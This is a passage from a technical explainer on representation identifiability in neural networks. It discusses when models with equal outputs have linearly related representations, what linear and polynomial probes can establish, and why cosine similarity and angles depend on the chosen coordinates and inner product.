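3. Repeat this for d pairs of outputs whose difference vectors are linearly independent in each model. With these vectors as the columns of L and L′, the d equations become L′ᵀf′(x) = Lᵀf(x).
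4. Both matrices are invertible, so f′(x) = Af(x) with A = (L′ᵀ)⁻¹Lᵀ. This A is the same for every input.

Step 3 works only if the outputs are varied enough, which Roeder and colleagues call the diversity condition. It requires at least d + 1 outputs. GPT-2 has enough, with about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025, *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*). The condition would still fail if the tokens' readout vectors all lay in a smaller subspace, but Roeder and colleagues argue that random starting weights rule this out with probability one.

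In the running example, let three outputs have the readout vectors (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1). The activation (2,3) gives the logits 0, 2 and 3. A second model with the activation (5,3) and the readout vectors (0,0), (1,−1) and (0,1) gives the same logits. Subtracting the first readout vector from the other two in each model makes L the identity and gives L′ the columns (1,−1) and (0,1). Step 4 then gives A = [[1,1],[0,1]].

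If the readout also adds a bias to each logit, the same steps give f′(x) = Af(x) + b for some constant vector b. A linear map followed by a constant shift is called an affine map.

In the proof, f can be any function of the input, so a particular architecture can restrict A further. For example, if two models both end with RMSNorm, with the gains folded into the readout, all their final representations have the same length, so A must preserve the length of every representation that occurs. If the inputs are varied enough, A must therefore be orthogonal.

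### When the outputs leave part of the space unused

Suppose the running example has only two outputs, with readout vectors (0,0) and (1,0). The diversity condition fails because a two-dimensional representation needs at least three outputs. The probabilities depend only on the first coordinate, so a second model could square the second coordinate on every input, turning (2,3) into (2,9), and still give the same probabilities. If the second coordinate can be negative, a linear probe can read its sign from the first model, but squaring removes the sign from the second model's representation.

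*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2025) shows what remains in such cases, and also when the two models have different numbers of dimensions. It isolates the part of f(x) that contributes to differences between logits, which in this example is the first coordinate. This part has the same dimension in any two models with the same probabilities, and an invertible linear map turns one model's version into the other's. The rest of the representation can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

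They then ask which linear properties all equivalent next-token predictors share. Suppose we append a question such as "Is the text written in English?" to a text. They say a model represents this question linearly if a fixed affine map takes the representation of the text alone to the representation of the text with the question, at least in the directions that distinguish the possible answers. A linear probe on the representation of the text alone can then reproduce the relative probabilities that the model would give to "yes" and "no" after the question. If these directions lie within the contributing part, either all models with the same probabilities represent the question linearly or none do. The probe predicts the model's own answer, which may differ from a human label.

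Researchers often find that the difference between the readout vectors of "easy" and "easiest" is parallel to the difference between those of "lucky" and "luckiest". Within the contributing part, this is equivalent to log[p(easy)/p(easiest)] being the same constant times log[p(lucky)/p(luckiest)] in every context. Models that assign the same probabilities therefore share this parallelism within the contributing part, but not necessarily outside it.

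Marconato and colleagues note that this doesn't explain why plots of the leading principal components of whole vectors often show parallel offsets, since large components outside the contributing part would dominate such plots and hide the offsets. They infer that these components are small in the models people have plotted. The diversity condition may happen to hold in those models, or training may tend to produce such solutions for reasons the theorem doesn't cover.

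### What carries over in a fitted probe

When the diversity condition holds, we can write any probe's weights as a combination of readout differences. Choose a reference output y₀ and d others, and let w = c₁(g(y₁) − g(y₀)) + … + c_d(g(y_d) − g(y₀)). By step 2 of the proof, the probe's score is

w·f(x) = c₁ log[p(y₁|x)/p(y₀|x)] + … + c_d log[p(y_d|x)/p(y₀|x)].

Every linear probe on the final representation is therefore a weighted sum of log probability ratios. Anyone could compute it from the outputs alone, so its score cannot depend on the internal coordinates. In the three-output example, the probe (1,0) equals the log ratio of the second output's probability to the first's, which is 2 in both models.

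If the scores stay the same, so does everything that depends only on them, such as the probe's accuracy and whether a flat boundary can separate two classes. Any invertible linear map also takes subspaces to subspaces and keeps parallel offsets parallel, with the ratio of their lengths unchanged.

An arbitrary linear map does not generally preserve a probe's weights. The rewriting turns the probe (1,0) into (1,−1), which has two nonzero weights instead of one and a length of 1.41 instead of 1. The distance from the activation to the boundary where the score is zero falls from 2 to 1.41. Some claims can therefore be interpreted only if the allowed transformations are restricted further. These include claims that a probe relies on only a few neurons, that an example lies further from one probe's boundary than another class's examples lie from a different probe's boundary, or that two probes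 meet at a particular angle.

| Property of a probe | General linear | Orthogonal | Permutation with scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores, accuracy, linear separability | survive | survive | survive |
| Number of nonzero weights | changes | changes | survives |
| Length of the weight vector, distance to the boundary | change | survive | change |
| Scores after refitting with the same L2 penalty | change | survive | change |

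A researcher can meaningfully count a probe's nonzero weights on the hidden units of a ReLU or SwiGLU layer, because the only transformations allowed there are permutations with scaling, which don't change the count. On a residual stream with RMSNorm, the count depends on an arbitrary rotation.

### How a penalty ties the probe to the coordinates

The last row of the table concerns how people fit probes, usually with an L2 penalty (λ times the squared length of w) to prevent overfitting. A rewriting can change that length, so refitting with the same λ can produce a probe with different scores.

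Suppose the amounts of the two features in the running example vary independently across the data, each with mean zero and variance one. We fit a probe to the amount of the first feature by minimizing the mean squared error plus the penalty. With λ = 1, this gives w = (0.5, 0) in the original coordinates and w = (0.4, −0.2) in the coordinates after A. On the running input, the original probe outputs 0.5 × 2 = 1, while the refitted one outputs 0.4 × 5 − 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. The refitted probe corresponds to the weights (0.4, 0.2) in the original coordinates, so its output also depends on the second feature. Without the penalty, both probes output the correct amount, 2.

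An L2 penalty favors directions in which the activations vary a lot, because a probe can use them with small weights. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, saw this effect when they compared DINOv3, a pretrained image model, with an untrained copy with random weights. They trained linear probes to predict the positions of people and animals in computer-drawn scenes. With one fixed penalty, the probes accounted for 88 percent of the variance in position in the pretrained model and 33 percent in the random one. Choosing the penalty by cross-validation raised the random network's figure to 66 percent, so much of the original gap came from the smaller scale of the random network's features.

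A penalty on the variance of the scores would not depend on the coordinates. In least-squares regression, however, penalizing their variance over the training data only scales all the weights equally, which doesn't reduce overfitting. A useful penalty has to favor some directions over others. Even without a penalty, the result can depend on the coordinates. With fewer examples than dimensions, many weight vectors fit the data perfectly, and gradient descent on the squared error, started from zero, finds the one that is shortest in the given coordinates.

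### Nonlinear probes that work in any coordinates

Some properties are present in a representation but can only be decoded by a nonlinear probe. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, ask which families of nonlinear probes are equally expressive in all affine coordinates. They consider families of continuous functions that meet two conditions. First, applying any invertible affine map to the activations and then applying a function from the family must amount to applying a single function from the family. Second, the family must be a finite-dimensional linear space, meaning that its members are the weighted sums of a fixed, finite list of functions. They prove that every such family, except the one containing only zero, consists of all polynomials up to some degree. Linear probes with a bias are the degree-one case.

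No smaller family works. For example, if a family contains h₁², replacing h₁ with h₁ + h₂ gives h₁² + 2h₁h₂ + h₂², so the family must also contain h₁h₂. Shifting h₁ by a constant adds linear and constant terms, so the family must contain those too. A family that contains ReLU fails because shifting the input moves the kink, and no finite list of functions covers every position.

A small MLP probe with a trainable first layer can absorb any affine map into its weights, so it too can produce the same scores in all coordinates. It fails only the theorem's second requirement, because adding two such probes generally takes twice as many hidden units. The theorem therefore doesn't show that MLP probes depend on the coordinates.

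A full quadratic probe on 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million coefficients. Lee and Kondor reduce this number by using products of two linear functionals, plus lower-degree terms. An affine map turns such a product into another of the same kind, whereas it generally adds many terms to a quadratic that has few nonzero ones. They checked this by transforming fitted probes with 20 random affine maps. The full quadratic reproduced its scores to within about 10⁻¹¹, while a quadratic restricted to 50 terms chosen in the original coordinates did far worse than always predicting the average, with an R² of −18.3.

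Their other experiments test whether the probe's degree matters. In one, they embedded two signs at random in 64 dimensions and used probes to predict whether the signs were equal. A linear probe stayed at chance, with a balanced accuracy of 50.1 percent, while a quadratic probe reached 100 percent. In another, on three small language models from the Pythia family, they took the scores of 30 linear probes on a subject and 30 on a verb, and used these scores to predict whether the subject and verb agree in number. They measured success by AUROC, the probability that a random positive example scores above a random negative one.

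| Method of combining the 60 scores | Pythia-70m | Pythia-160m | Pythia-410m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.733 | 0.740 | 0.755 |
| Full quadratic | 0.819 | 0.855 | 0.872 |
| One product of two functionals, plus lower-degree terms | 0.901 | 0.930 | 0.955 |

The full quadratic fitted the training data almost perfectly, so it probably did worse than the smaller family because it overfitted. Agreement is the product of two signs by construction, so the experiment confirms that these probes find a product where one exists. It gives little evidence of how often the properties researchers care about have this form.

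### Models with nearly equal outputs

Separately trained models never give exactly the same probabilities, but Lee and Kondor also report a robust version of the theorem. If two models' output scores are approximately equal, their representations are approximately linearly related, with an error that depends on how well conditioned the readout is.

Let W and W′ be the readout matrices for the representations f and f′, and suppose the logits Wf(x) and W′f′(x) differ by a vector no longer than ε on every input. Multiplying both by the pseudoinverse of W′, which recovers f′(x) from W′f′(x), shows that f′(x) lies within ε/s of a fixed linear function of f(x), where s is the smallest factor by which W′ scales the length of any vector. If W′ shrinks vectors in some direction almost to zero, s is small, and f′(x) can differ substantially from that linear function along that direction even when the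 logits nearly agree.

Nielsen and colleagues obtain a negative result because they measure closeness differently. They start with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which averages the differences between two models' log-probabilities, weighted by the first model's probabilities, so differences on unlikely outputs add little to it. Suppose one classifier gives an image the probabilities 0.999 for "cat", 0.000999 for "dog" and 0.000001 for "truck", and another swaps the probabilities of "dog" and "truck". The KL divergence is only 0.007, but the log-probabilities of "dog" differ by 6.9.

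Two models can provably have an arbitrarily small KL divergence even when no linear map comes close to relating their representations. In the construction used for the proof, each input's representation is closest in direction to its own class's readout vector, and the second model rearranges the classes in space. Lengthening all the readout vectors makes both models assign more probability to the same answers without moving the representations. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 lowered the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001. The mean canonical correlation, which is 1 for linearly related representations, never rose above 0.001.

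This is compatible with Lee and Kondor's result. As the readout vectors grow, the logits of the unlikely classes move further apart, so the condition of nearly equal scores fails. The construction also shows that two classifiers can both have almost no training loss even when their representations are far from linearly related.

Nielsen and colleagues then define a distance that compares rescaled log-probabilities without weighting outputs by how likely they are. If this distance is at most ε, their measure of dissimilarity between representations is at most 2dε, where d is the number of dimensions. The bound is informative only when it is below 1, which requires ε below 0.25 for two dimensions and below about 0.0001 for 4,096. It also requires a comparison over every class but one. These requirements make the bound more a theoretical result than a practical test for a large language model.

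In their experiments, two image classifiers with two-dimensional representations reached test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but one placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The canonical correlation between the representations was 0.55. The KL divergence between the models was about 1.1, so they illustrate that similar accuracy does not guarantee similar representations, but not the stronger theorem about nearly equal distributions. On a synthetic task, however, wider networks learned closer distributions and more similar representations.

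How much a probe's score can differ between two similar models depends on the coefficients in its weighted sum of log ratios. Small differences in the log ratios change the score only slightly if small coefficients are enough to express the probe, but they can change it a great deal if the coefficients have to be large. The comparison has to include the log-probabilities of unlikely outputs, which can differ greatly even when the models' losses are similar and the KL divergence between them is small.

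Linear maps can also transfer probes between models whose outputs are not close. Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen-2.5-7B and aligned its activations with those of Mistral-7B using unlabeled texts run through both models. Without any labels for Mistral, the sentiment probe had an AUROC of 0.972 there, against 0.975 on Qwen, while the jailbreaking probe fell from 0.974 to 0.669. This map covered only the directions used by the 11 probes. In another test, a privacy-violation probe lay almost entirely outside the directions covered by a set of eight probes. Its AUROC on Mistral was 0.677 with a map restricted to those directions and 0.929 with a map of the full activations. Lee and Kondor treat the lower figure as a useful warning that the set of probes did not cover the concept, but the higher figure shows that a linear map could transfer it.

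### Decodable, represented and used

A successful probe shows that a property is linearly decodable, meaning that some linear functional recovers it. This is a modest finding, because a linear probe can recover almost any smooth function of the input from a wide enough random network. Kutluozen and colleagues passed two hidden numbers through fixed random functions and then through an untrained MLP. When the MLP had about 100 neurons, a linear probe recovered both numbers almost perfectly.

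They therefore use a stricter standard for a linear representation, under which the properties in question must account for most of the variance of the activations. They propose three tests:

- Reverse predictivity: fit a linear map from the properties to the activations, and measure the share of the activations' variance it accounts for.
- Spectral concentration: measure how far the leading principal components are linear functions of the properties.
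- Transfer: train the probe under one condition and evaluate it under another.

On the drawn scenes, DINOv3 had a reverse predictivity of 0.18, against 0.02 for its random copy. The spectrum of the activations sets an upper limit on this figure. In one of the two drawing styles, the pretrained model reached 35 percent of its limit and the random one 5 percent. The leading principal components of the pretrained model also carried more information about position. Moving a probe from one drawing style to the other lowered the correlation between predicted and true positions from 0.91 to 0.65 in the pretrained model and from 0.51 to 0.23 in the random one. Pretraining had added structure, but most of the variance had no linear relation to the positions.

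Reverse predictivity and spectral concentration both depend on the coordinates. If the two features of the running example again vary independently with variance one, the first accounts for half of the total variance of (h₁,h₂), but a third after the map A. Rotations preserve both measures, so the measures make sense for comparing rewritings of a residual stream with RMSNorm, but they cannot be properties of the function wherever all invertible maps apply. In Kutluozen and colleagues' simulation, networks trained with and without weight decay both allowed perfect linear decoding, but their reverse predictivity was 0.99 and 0.78, respectively. A transfer test uses only the probe's scores, so its result does not change under any linear map if the probe has no coordinate-dependent penalty.

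A property can be decodable, or account for a large share of the variance, without the model using it. In the two-output example, a probe can read the second feature from (2,3), although that feature never affects the probabilities. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) formally distinguishes representing a property from using it. In the survey's weaker sense, a property is linearly represented if some linear probe predicts it with an error below a stated tolerance, for a named model, layer and data distribution. The model uses the representation if a specified intervention on it changes the output as a change in the property should. A probe can support only the claim that the property is represented.

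### Layers before the last

The identifiability theorem covers only the vector that the readout multiplies. At earlier layers, nonlinear computation separates the representation from the output, so one model could carry a quantity t in its residual stream and another t³, with later MLP blocks compensating so that the outputs match. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem. The rewritings available at those layers set a lower bound on the ambiguity. A probe's score survives every linear rewriting, but another model with the same outputs isn't guaranteed to have a matching linear probe.

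Yet the clearest evidence of linear structure comes from intermediate layers, and Lee and colleagues list the reason as an open question. In one 28-layer model, probing and steering for properties such as truthfulness and refusal worked best at layer 15. The survey also reviews work by Nanda and colleagues on a seven-layer model trained on Othello moves. Linear probes for whether a piece was black or white were only 62 to 75 percent accurate, while probes for whether it belonged to the player about to move reached 99 percent at the fourth layer. A piece's color depends on the product of two signs, one for whether the piece belongs to the player about to move and one for whether that player is black or white, so a quadratic probe might recover the color where a linear one fails.

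In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) offer a partial explanation for linear structure in earlier layers. Attention heads read and write the values they pass between tokens through linear maps, and Saurez and colleagues prove that a feature decoded through such a map must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. But their theorem assumes that the feature is linearly decodable, so it doesn't explain why a model would represent it that way.

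In a more informative experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, with an MLP in place of the usual linear readout. The network reached about 95 percent accuracy on validation data, but a linear probe on the same activations reached only about 20 percent. In some other runs, the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and the linear probe succeeded. The MLP blocks in an ordinary transformer also compute nonlinear functions of the activations, so a linear probe's failure at an earlier layer is weak evidence that the model does not represent the property.

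## Judging a claim about angles and similarity

A probe's scores stay the same under every invertible linear map, but researchers often also compare the directions themselves. They report that two features are perpendicular, that two texts have similar activations, or that an input's nearest neighbors share its meaning. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the dot product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones.

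Angles and lengths depend on the choice of inner product. The dot product of two vectors x and y gives Euclidean angles. Every other inner product has the form xᵀGy, where G is a symmetric matrix and xᵀGx is positive for every nonzero x.

### Which maps preserve an angle

If a rewriting turns every displacement x into Ax, the dot product of two displacements becomes (Ax)·(Ay) = xᵀ(AᵀA)y. Taking dot products in the new coordinates is therefore the same as using the inner product xᵀGy in the old ones, where G = AᵀA. For the matrix of the running example, G = [[1,1],[1,2]]. Under this inner product, the feature directions u and v have an inner product of 1 and lengths of 1 and 1.41, so their cosine rises from 0 to 0.71, which corresponds to the 45-degree angle found earlier.

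A linear map preserves all right angles only if it is an orthogonal map multiplied by a nonzero number, and such a map preserves every other angle too. To see this in two dimensions, suppose a matrix A preserves right angles. Its columns are the images of (1,0) and (0,1), so they are perpendicular. A also sends the perpendicular vectors (1,1) and (1,−1) to the sum and difference of its columns. The dot product of that sum and difference equals the difference between the columns' squared lengths. It must be zero, so the columns have equal length, and A is an orthogonal matrix times a number. The same argument works for every pair of axes in higher dimensions. The claim that two features are perpendicular is therefore just as fragile as the claim that their cosine is 0.3.

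How far a map can change a right angle depends on its condition number κ, the ratio of its largest stretch to its smallest. After the map is applied, the cosine between two originally perpendicular vectors can be as large as (κ²−1)/(κ²+1). This limit is 0.75 for the running example's A, which has κ = 2.62, and 0.995 for a map with κ = 20.

Cosines between activations, unlike cosines between displacements, also depend on where the origin is. The activations (2,3) and (3,2) have a cosine of 0.92, but after subtracting their mean, (2.5,2.5), they have a cosine of −1. The next layer's bias can often compensate for such a shift. Yao and colleagues note that subtracting the mean activation first makes the cosine independent of the origin.

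### Identical predictions, different neighbors

Those bounds describe the worst case. To see what happens to ordinary activations, Cain repeated the earlier digit experiment on a small convolutional network that reached 68 percent test accuracy after five epochs of training on CIFAR-10. Every prediction again stayed the same, and the logits changed by at most about 0.00001. Cosines changed by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.13 for the digits, but the overlap between lists of nearest neighbors was 0.72 in both cases.

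Cain then varied the condition number. At κ = 1 the map is orthogonal, so it preserved the cosines. At κ = 20 the cosines still changed by an average of only 0.08, but the overlap fell to 0.63, which means about 7.7 of ten neighbors stayed the same, and 37 percent of images had a new nearest neighbor. Neighbor rankings are fragile because they can depend on small differences between cosines.

In a layer that ends in ReLU, the architecture allows only reordering and positive rescaling of the units, so most of the matrices in such an experiment make changes that no rewriting of that layer could produce. But rescaling the units by different amounts is enough to change a cosine, and some training objectives do not rule that out.

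### A similarity that training leaves undetermined

*Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies the problem in recommender systems. The data form a table X with a row for each user and a column for each item, such as a film. Matrix factorization gives every item two vectors, a and b, with k entries each. A user's vector is the sum of the a vectors of the items they have used, and the predicted score for an item is the dot product of the user's vector with the item's b vector. People then use the cosine between two items' b vectors to measure how similar the items are, although training never used that cosine.

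Steck and colleagues compare two common training objectives. Both minimize the squared prediction error plus λ times a penalty:

- The product penalty adds up the squared dot products a·b over all pairs of items.
- The separate penalty adds up the squared entries of all the user vectors and all the b vectors.

With the product penalty, the objective depends only on dot products between an a vector and a b vector, so it stays the same if we triple one coordinate of every b and divide that coordinate of every a by 3. But this rescaling can change the cosine between two b vectors. The cosine between (1,0) and (1,1) is 0.71, and it becomes 0.95 if we triple the first coordinate or 0.32 if we triple the second. An item at (1,1) starts out equally similar to items at (1,0) and (0,1), so its nearest neighbor depends on which coordinate we triple.

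Steck and colleagues describe this freedom as rotations plus a separate scale for each coordinate, which together amount to the full general linear ambiguity.

A table with two users and two items shows how much the cosine between items can vary among equally good solutions. Let the rows of X be (1.25, 0.75) and (0.75, 1.25), with λ = 1 and k = 2. The paper's formula gives the best dot products between a and b vectors as 0.5 for an item with itself and 0.3 for two different items. One solution has the b vectors (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), whose cosine is 0, and the a vectors (0.57, 0.14) and (0.57, −0.14). Exchanging the a and b vectors changes the cosine between the items to 0.88, and splitting the scale evenly between a and b makes it 0.6.

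The zero in this table is one case of a general result. Steck and colleagues find that whenever k equals the number of items, one solution gives every pair of different items a cosine of zero. In another solution, the cosines between users equal those between their rows of the raw data, so they could have been computed without the model.

The separate penalty removes the freedom to rescale coordinates. Suppose the users' squared entries in one coordinate add up to 1 and the items' add up to 16, for a total of 17. Doubling that coordinate for the users and halving it for the items leaves the predictions unchanged and lowers the total to 4 + 4 = 8, the lowest any rescaling can reach. Training therefore makes the two sums equal in each coordinate.

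The same reasoning rules out every map except rotations and reflections. Let the rows of P be the user vectors and the rows of Q the item vectors. At the minimum, PᵀP = QᵀQ = S, because otherwise some small linear change would lower the penalty. Suppose the model uses all k dimensions, so that S is invertible. Multiplying the user vectors by M and the item vectors by M⁻ᵀ changes the penalty from 2tr(S) to tr(GS) + tr(G⁻¹S), where G = MᵀM and tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. Along each eigenvector of G, with eigenvalue e, the factor 2 becomes e + 1/e, which is larger than 2 unless e = 1. The penalty therefore rises unless G is the identity, which means M is orthogonal.

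A unique cosine can still depend on the strength of the penalty. In the two-item table, the separate penalty gives a cosine of 0.6 as λ approaches zero, 0.75 at λ = 0.25, and 1 from λ = 0.5 until the penalty is strong enough to shrink all the vectors to zero. Steck and colleagues leave open whether the unique answer captures similarity of meaning any better. They also point out that the product penalty, which leaves the cosines arbitrary, is equivalent to randomly deleting some inputs during training (dropout), and that it predicted held-out data better in earlier work.

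A simulation in which 20,000 users bought from 1,000 items in five clusters illustrates the problem, using 50-dimensional vectors. Three reasonable scalings of one solution under the product penalty produced visibly different patterns of item similarity, and the separate penalty produced another. The comparison is visual, with no score for how well each pattern recovers the clusters.

The balancing argument applies to any two weight matrices that affect the output only through their product, such as the two layers of a linear network with an L2 penalty on both. It assumes that training has reached the lowest penalty possible for the function the model computes. Even then, the angle is a property of the smallest-weight version of the model, not of the function it computes.

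One remedy that Steck and colleagues propose is to compare two users by the cosine between their lists of predicted scores for all items, without using the internal coordinates. Any change of coordinates that preserves the predictions also preserves this cosine.

### Training on the unit sphere

Another remedy is to train on cosines from the start. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (Bouhsine, 2026) makes this its main reply to Steck and colleagues. Bouhsine accepts their result for models trained on dot products, and agrees that normalizing the vectors to length one after training doesn't help, because the arbitrary scaling has already distorted their directions. But he argues that the ambiguity disappears when the vectors are kept at length one during training, as in CLIP, a model that matches images with captions. For these unit vectors, one minus the cosine equals half the squared Euclidean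 distance, so both measures give the same nearest neighbors.

In his proof, Bouhsine rescales each coordinate by its own positive factor and claims that any such rescaling other than the identity would push some vector off the sphere. A vector (x₁, …, x_k) keeps its length under factors cᵢ when the sum of (cᵢ² − 1)xᵢ² is zero. Bouhsine concludes that every term must be zero, but positive and negative terms can cancel. For example, multiplying the first coordinate by √1.5 and the second by √0.5 keeps both (1,1)/√2 and (1,−1)/√2 at length one but changes their cosine from 0 to 0.5. If the training constraint applies only to the item vectors, applying the inverse rescaling to the user vectors leaves the predictions unchanged.

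More items close this gap. Each item gives one equation for the k unknown factors, so k items in general position leave only the identity. But a loss that depends only on dot products between users and items allows any invertible M, and fixing M up to a rotation takes k(k+1)/2 items. With 50 dimensions, that is 1,275 items, more than the 1,000 in the simulation by Steck and colleagues, so constraining the item vectors alone would not have made those cosines unique. A model that normalizes the vectors of millions of different images or texts easily has enough items.

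Bouhsine's conclusion is sound when there are enough vectors, but it concerns only uniqueness. He also writes that cosines from such models reflect genuine semantic relationships, though the note contains no experiment that tests this.

### Normalization layers: a derivation

The count of vectors also applies to language models that end in RMSNorm. Suppose two such models meet the diversity condition and give the same probabilities, with the gains folded into the readout and no bias on the logits. As noted earlier, the matrix M that takes f(x) to f′(x) must then preserve the length of every final representation, so each input x gives the equation

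f(x)ᵀ(MᵀM − I)f(x) = 0.

The matrix MᵀM − I is symmetric, so it has d(d+1)/2 independent entries, and each input gives one linear equation for them. If d(d+1)/2 inputs give independent equations, all the entries must be zero and M is orthogonal. In two dimensions this takes three inputs, but the example that Bouhsine's proof does not cover has only two. Adding (1,0) as a third would reveal the rescaling, which changes that vector's length from 1 to 1.22. A model with 4,096 dimensions needs 8,390,656 inputs, but an ordinary training corpus contains far more, because every position in every text is an input. If a bias on the logits also allows a constant shift, d(d+3)/2 independent equations are needed, and they also force the shift to be zero.

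Under these conditions, cosines between final representations are the same in every model of this kind with the same outputs. In practice, the outputs agree only approximately, and activations may barely vary in some directions. The equations then only weakly constrain how M acts on those directions, so the angles there are less certain.

Gains also affect cosines. Suppose two models are identical except that one has a gain of 3 on a coordinate, while the other has a gain of 1 there and readout weights three times as large for that coordinate. They compute the same function, but cosines measured after the gain differ. A researcher should therefore measure cosines on the normalized vector before the gain is applied.

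### Choosing an inner product

Where the allowed maps go beyond rotations and uniform scaling, reporting an angle requires a reason for preferring one inner product. Methods that don't report angles can also depend on the choice of inner product. Yao and colleagues point out that principal components require an inner product, while a difference of means does not. Sparse autoencoders, which describe each activation as a combination of a few learned directions, also require one. They are trained to minimize the squared Euclidean length of the error, and only orthogonal maps preserve that length for every possible error.

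The training process provides one argument for the Euclidean choice. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) analyze a simplified model of next-token prediction in which hidden binary concepts determine both the contexts and the words. Part of learning is then to separate contexts where a concept is on from contexts where it is off. If the context vectors stay fixed, gradient descent moves towards the direction that separates them by the widest Euclidean margin. Jiang and colleagues argue that this bias can make independent concepts almost perpendicular in the Euclidean sense, although the loss itself does not single out any inner product. If real training behaves this way, Euclidean angles carry some information about what gradient descent produces, but not about the function the model computes.

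Whitening multiplies the activations by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is their covariance matrix, so that their covariance becomes the identity. The dot product of two displacements x and y after whitening is xᵀΣ⁻¹y. Invertible linear maps do not change this value, because Σ changes along with the activations. If the two features of the running example vary independently with variance one, Σ is the identity and u and v are perpendicular. After A is applied, Σ becomes [[2,1],[1,1]], and the whitened angle between their images, (1,0) and (1,1), is still 90 degrees.

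The angle now depends on the data instead. If the two features have a correlation of 0.5 in another set of texts, the whitened angle between u and v is 120 degrees. For probes, the matching formula is wᵀΣw′, and the resulting cosine is the correlation between the two probes' scores. This angle is easier to interpret than most because two probes are perpendicular when their scores are uncorrelated on the chosen inputs.

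Whitening can also change a representation drastically. In Cain's digit classifier, the variances along the principal directions ran from 0.015 to 36.6, and whitening brought them all to within about 0.000006 of 1. It stretched the lowest-variance direction by a factor of 8.2 and shrank the highest-variance direction by a factor of 6.0, which gives a condition number of about 49. If the low-variance directions carry mostly noise, whitening amplifies it. Cain calls whitened coordinates canonical, but he checks only that the variances become equal, not that the resulting neighbors are any more alike.

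*Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (Hu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) uses a related inner product for internal activations. Hu, Cao and colleagues look for a set of directions, called atoms, that can be combined a few at a time to form each activation. They define G as (DDᵀ)⁻¹, where the columns of D are the atoms. In models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families, they find that the angles between activations are centered away from 90 degrees under the Euclidean inner product and at 90 degrees under the one defined by G.

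They take this as evidence that the inner product captures the underlying geometry. But if we compute such a G from the same vectors whose angles we then measure, the result is nearly guaranteed, because the inner product averaged over all pairs is then at most 1/d of the average squared length, whatever the vectors represent. Hu and colleagues also argue that the general linear ambiguity at the readout extends to every hidden layer. As shown earlier, the normalization steps prevent this in the residual stream.

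### The causal inner product

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) choose an inner product based on meaning. They define a concept as a binary property, such as male or female, that can change while everything else stays the same. The average difference between the readout vectors of word pairs that differ in the concept, such as "king" and "queen", gives the concept's direction. Two concepts are causally separable if they can vary independently. Gender and the choice between English and French are separable because each combination has a word ("king", "queen", "roi" and "reine"). The choice between English and French and the choice between English and Russian are not separable, because a word cannot be French and Russian at once.

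A causal inner product is one that makes the directions of all causally separable concepts perpendicular. To find one, Park and colleagues assume that if we draw a word uniformly from the vocabulary, its value for one concept is uncorrelated with its value for a separable one. This leads to a family of inner products with d free scale factors. They set all of these to one, for convenience rather than on principle, and obtain

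⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(g)⁻¹ b,

where Cov(g) is the covariance of the readout vectors, with every token in the vocabulary counted once. This is whitening applied to the readout vectors, so the result survives every invertible linear map.

Suppose a vocabulary has four words, "king", "queen", "roi" and "reine", with readout vectors (0,0), (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). The gender direction is then (1,0) and the language direction is (0,1). Rewriting the activations with the running example's A changes the gender direction to (1,−1) and leaves the language direction unchanged.

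| Angle between gender and language | Original | After the rewriting | Original, without "reine" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | 90° | 135° | 90° |
| Causal | 90° | 90° | 60° |

The last column shows that the causal angle depends on which tokens are in the vocabulary. Without "reine", none of the three remaining words is both French and female, so gender and language become correlated.

For displacements of the final activation, the corresponding inner product is xᵀCov(g)y. Adding x to an activation changes each token's logit by x·g, so xᵀCov(g)y is the covariance between the logit changes that x and y cause, taken across the vocabulary with rare and common tokens weighted equally. The causal inner product therefore compares vectors by their effects on the outputs, like the remedy that compares users by their predicted scores. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis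 Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) derives the matching formula for the length of a displacement.

Park and colleagues motivate it by noting that the training loss depends only on the probabilities, and so gives no reason to prefer one inner product on the readout vectors over another. This holds if the function producing the final activations is unrestricted. But their test model, LLaMA-2 with 7 billion parameters, ends in RMSNorm. By the derivation above, once the RMSNorm gains are folded into the readout vectors, the Euclidean angles between differences of those vectors are also unique, given enough inputs. For such a model, we still need to determine which angles reflect meaning.

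The experiments covered 27 concepts, of which 22 came from a standard set of analogies, four were pairs of languages, and one was how common a word is. For every concept except the relation between a thing and its part, the difference between the words in a pair aligned with the concept's direction more than the difference between random words did, even when the direction was computed without that pair. Most pairs of concepts were nearly perpendicular under the causal inner product, but the inner products were larger among verb concepts and among language pairs.

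In a steering test, they multiplied the gender direction by Cov(g)⁻¹ to get a displacement, then added it to the final activation. This made "queen" more likely relative to "king" without affecting the choice between "King" and "king". The result adds little to the finding that the directions are nearly perpendicular. Because the logits are linear in the final activation, the change in the log odds of "King" over "king" equals the size of the step times the causal inner product between that word pair's difference and the gender direction. If this inner product is near zero, the step must leave those odds almost unchanged.

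The method also applies to a limited range of concepts. Nguyen and Leng object that no pair of single tokens expresses truthfulness, and that "king" and "queen" differ in first letter and playing-card rank as well as in gender.

### Nearly perpendicular by default

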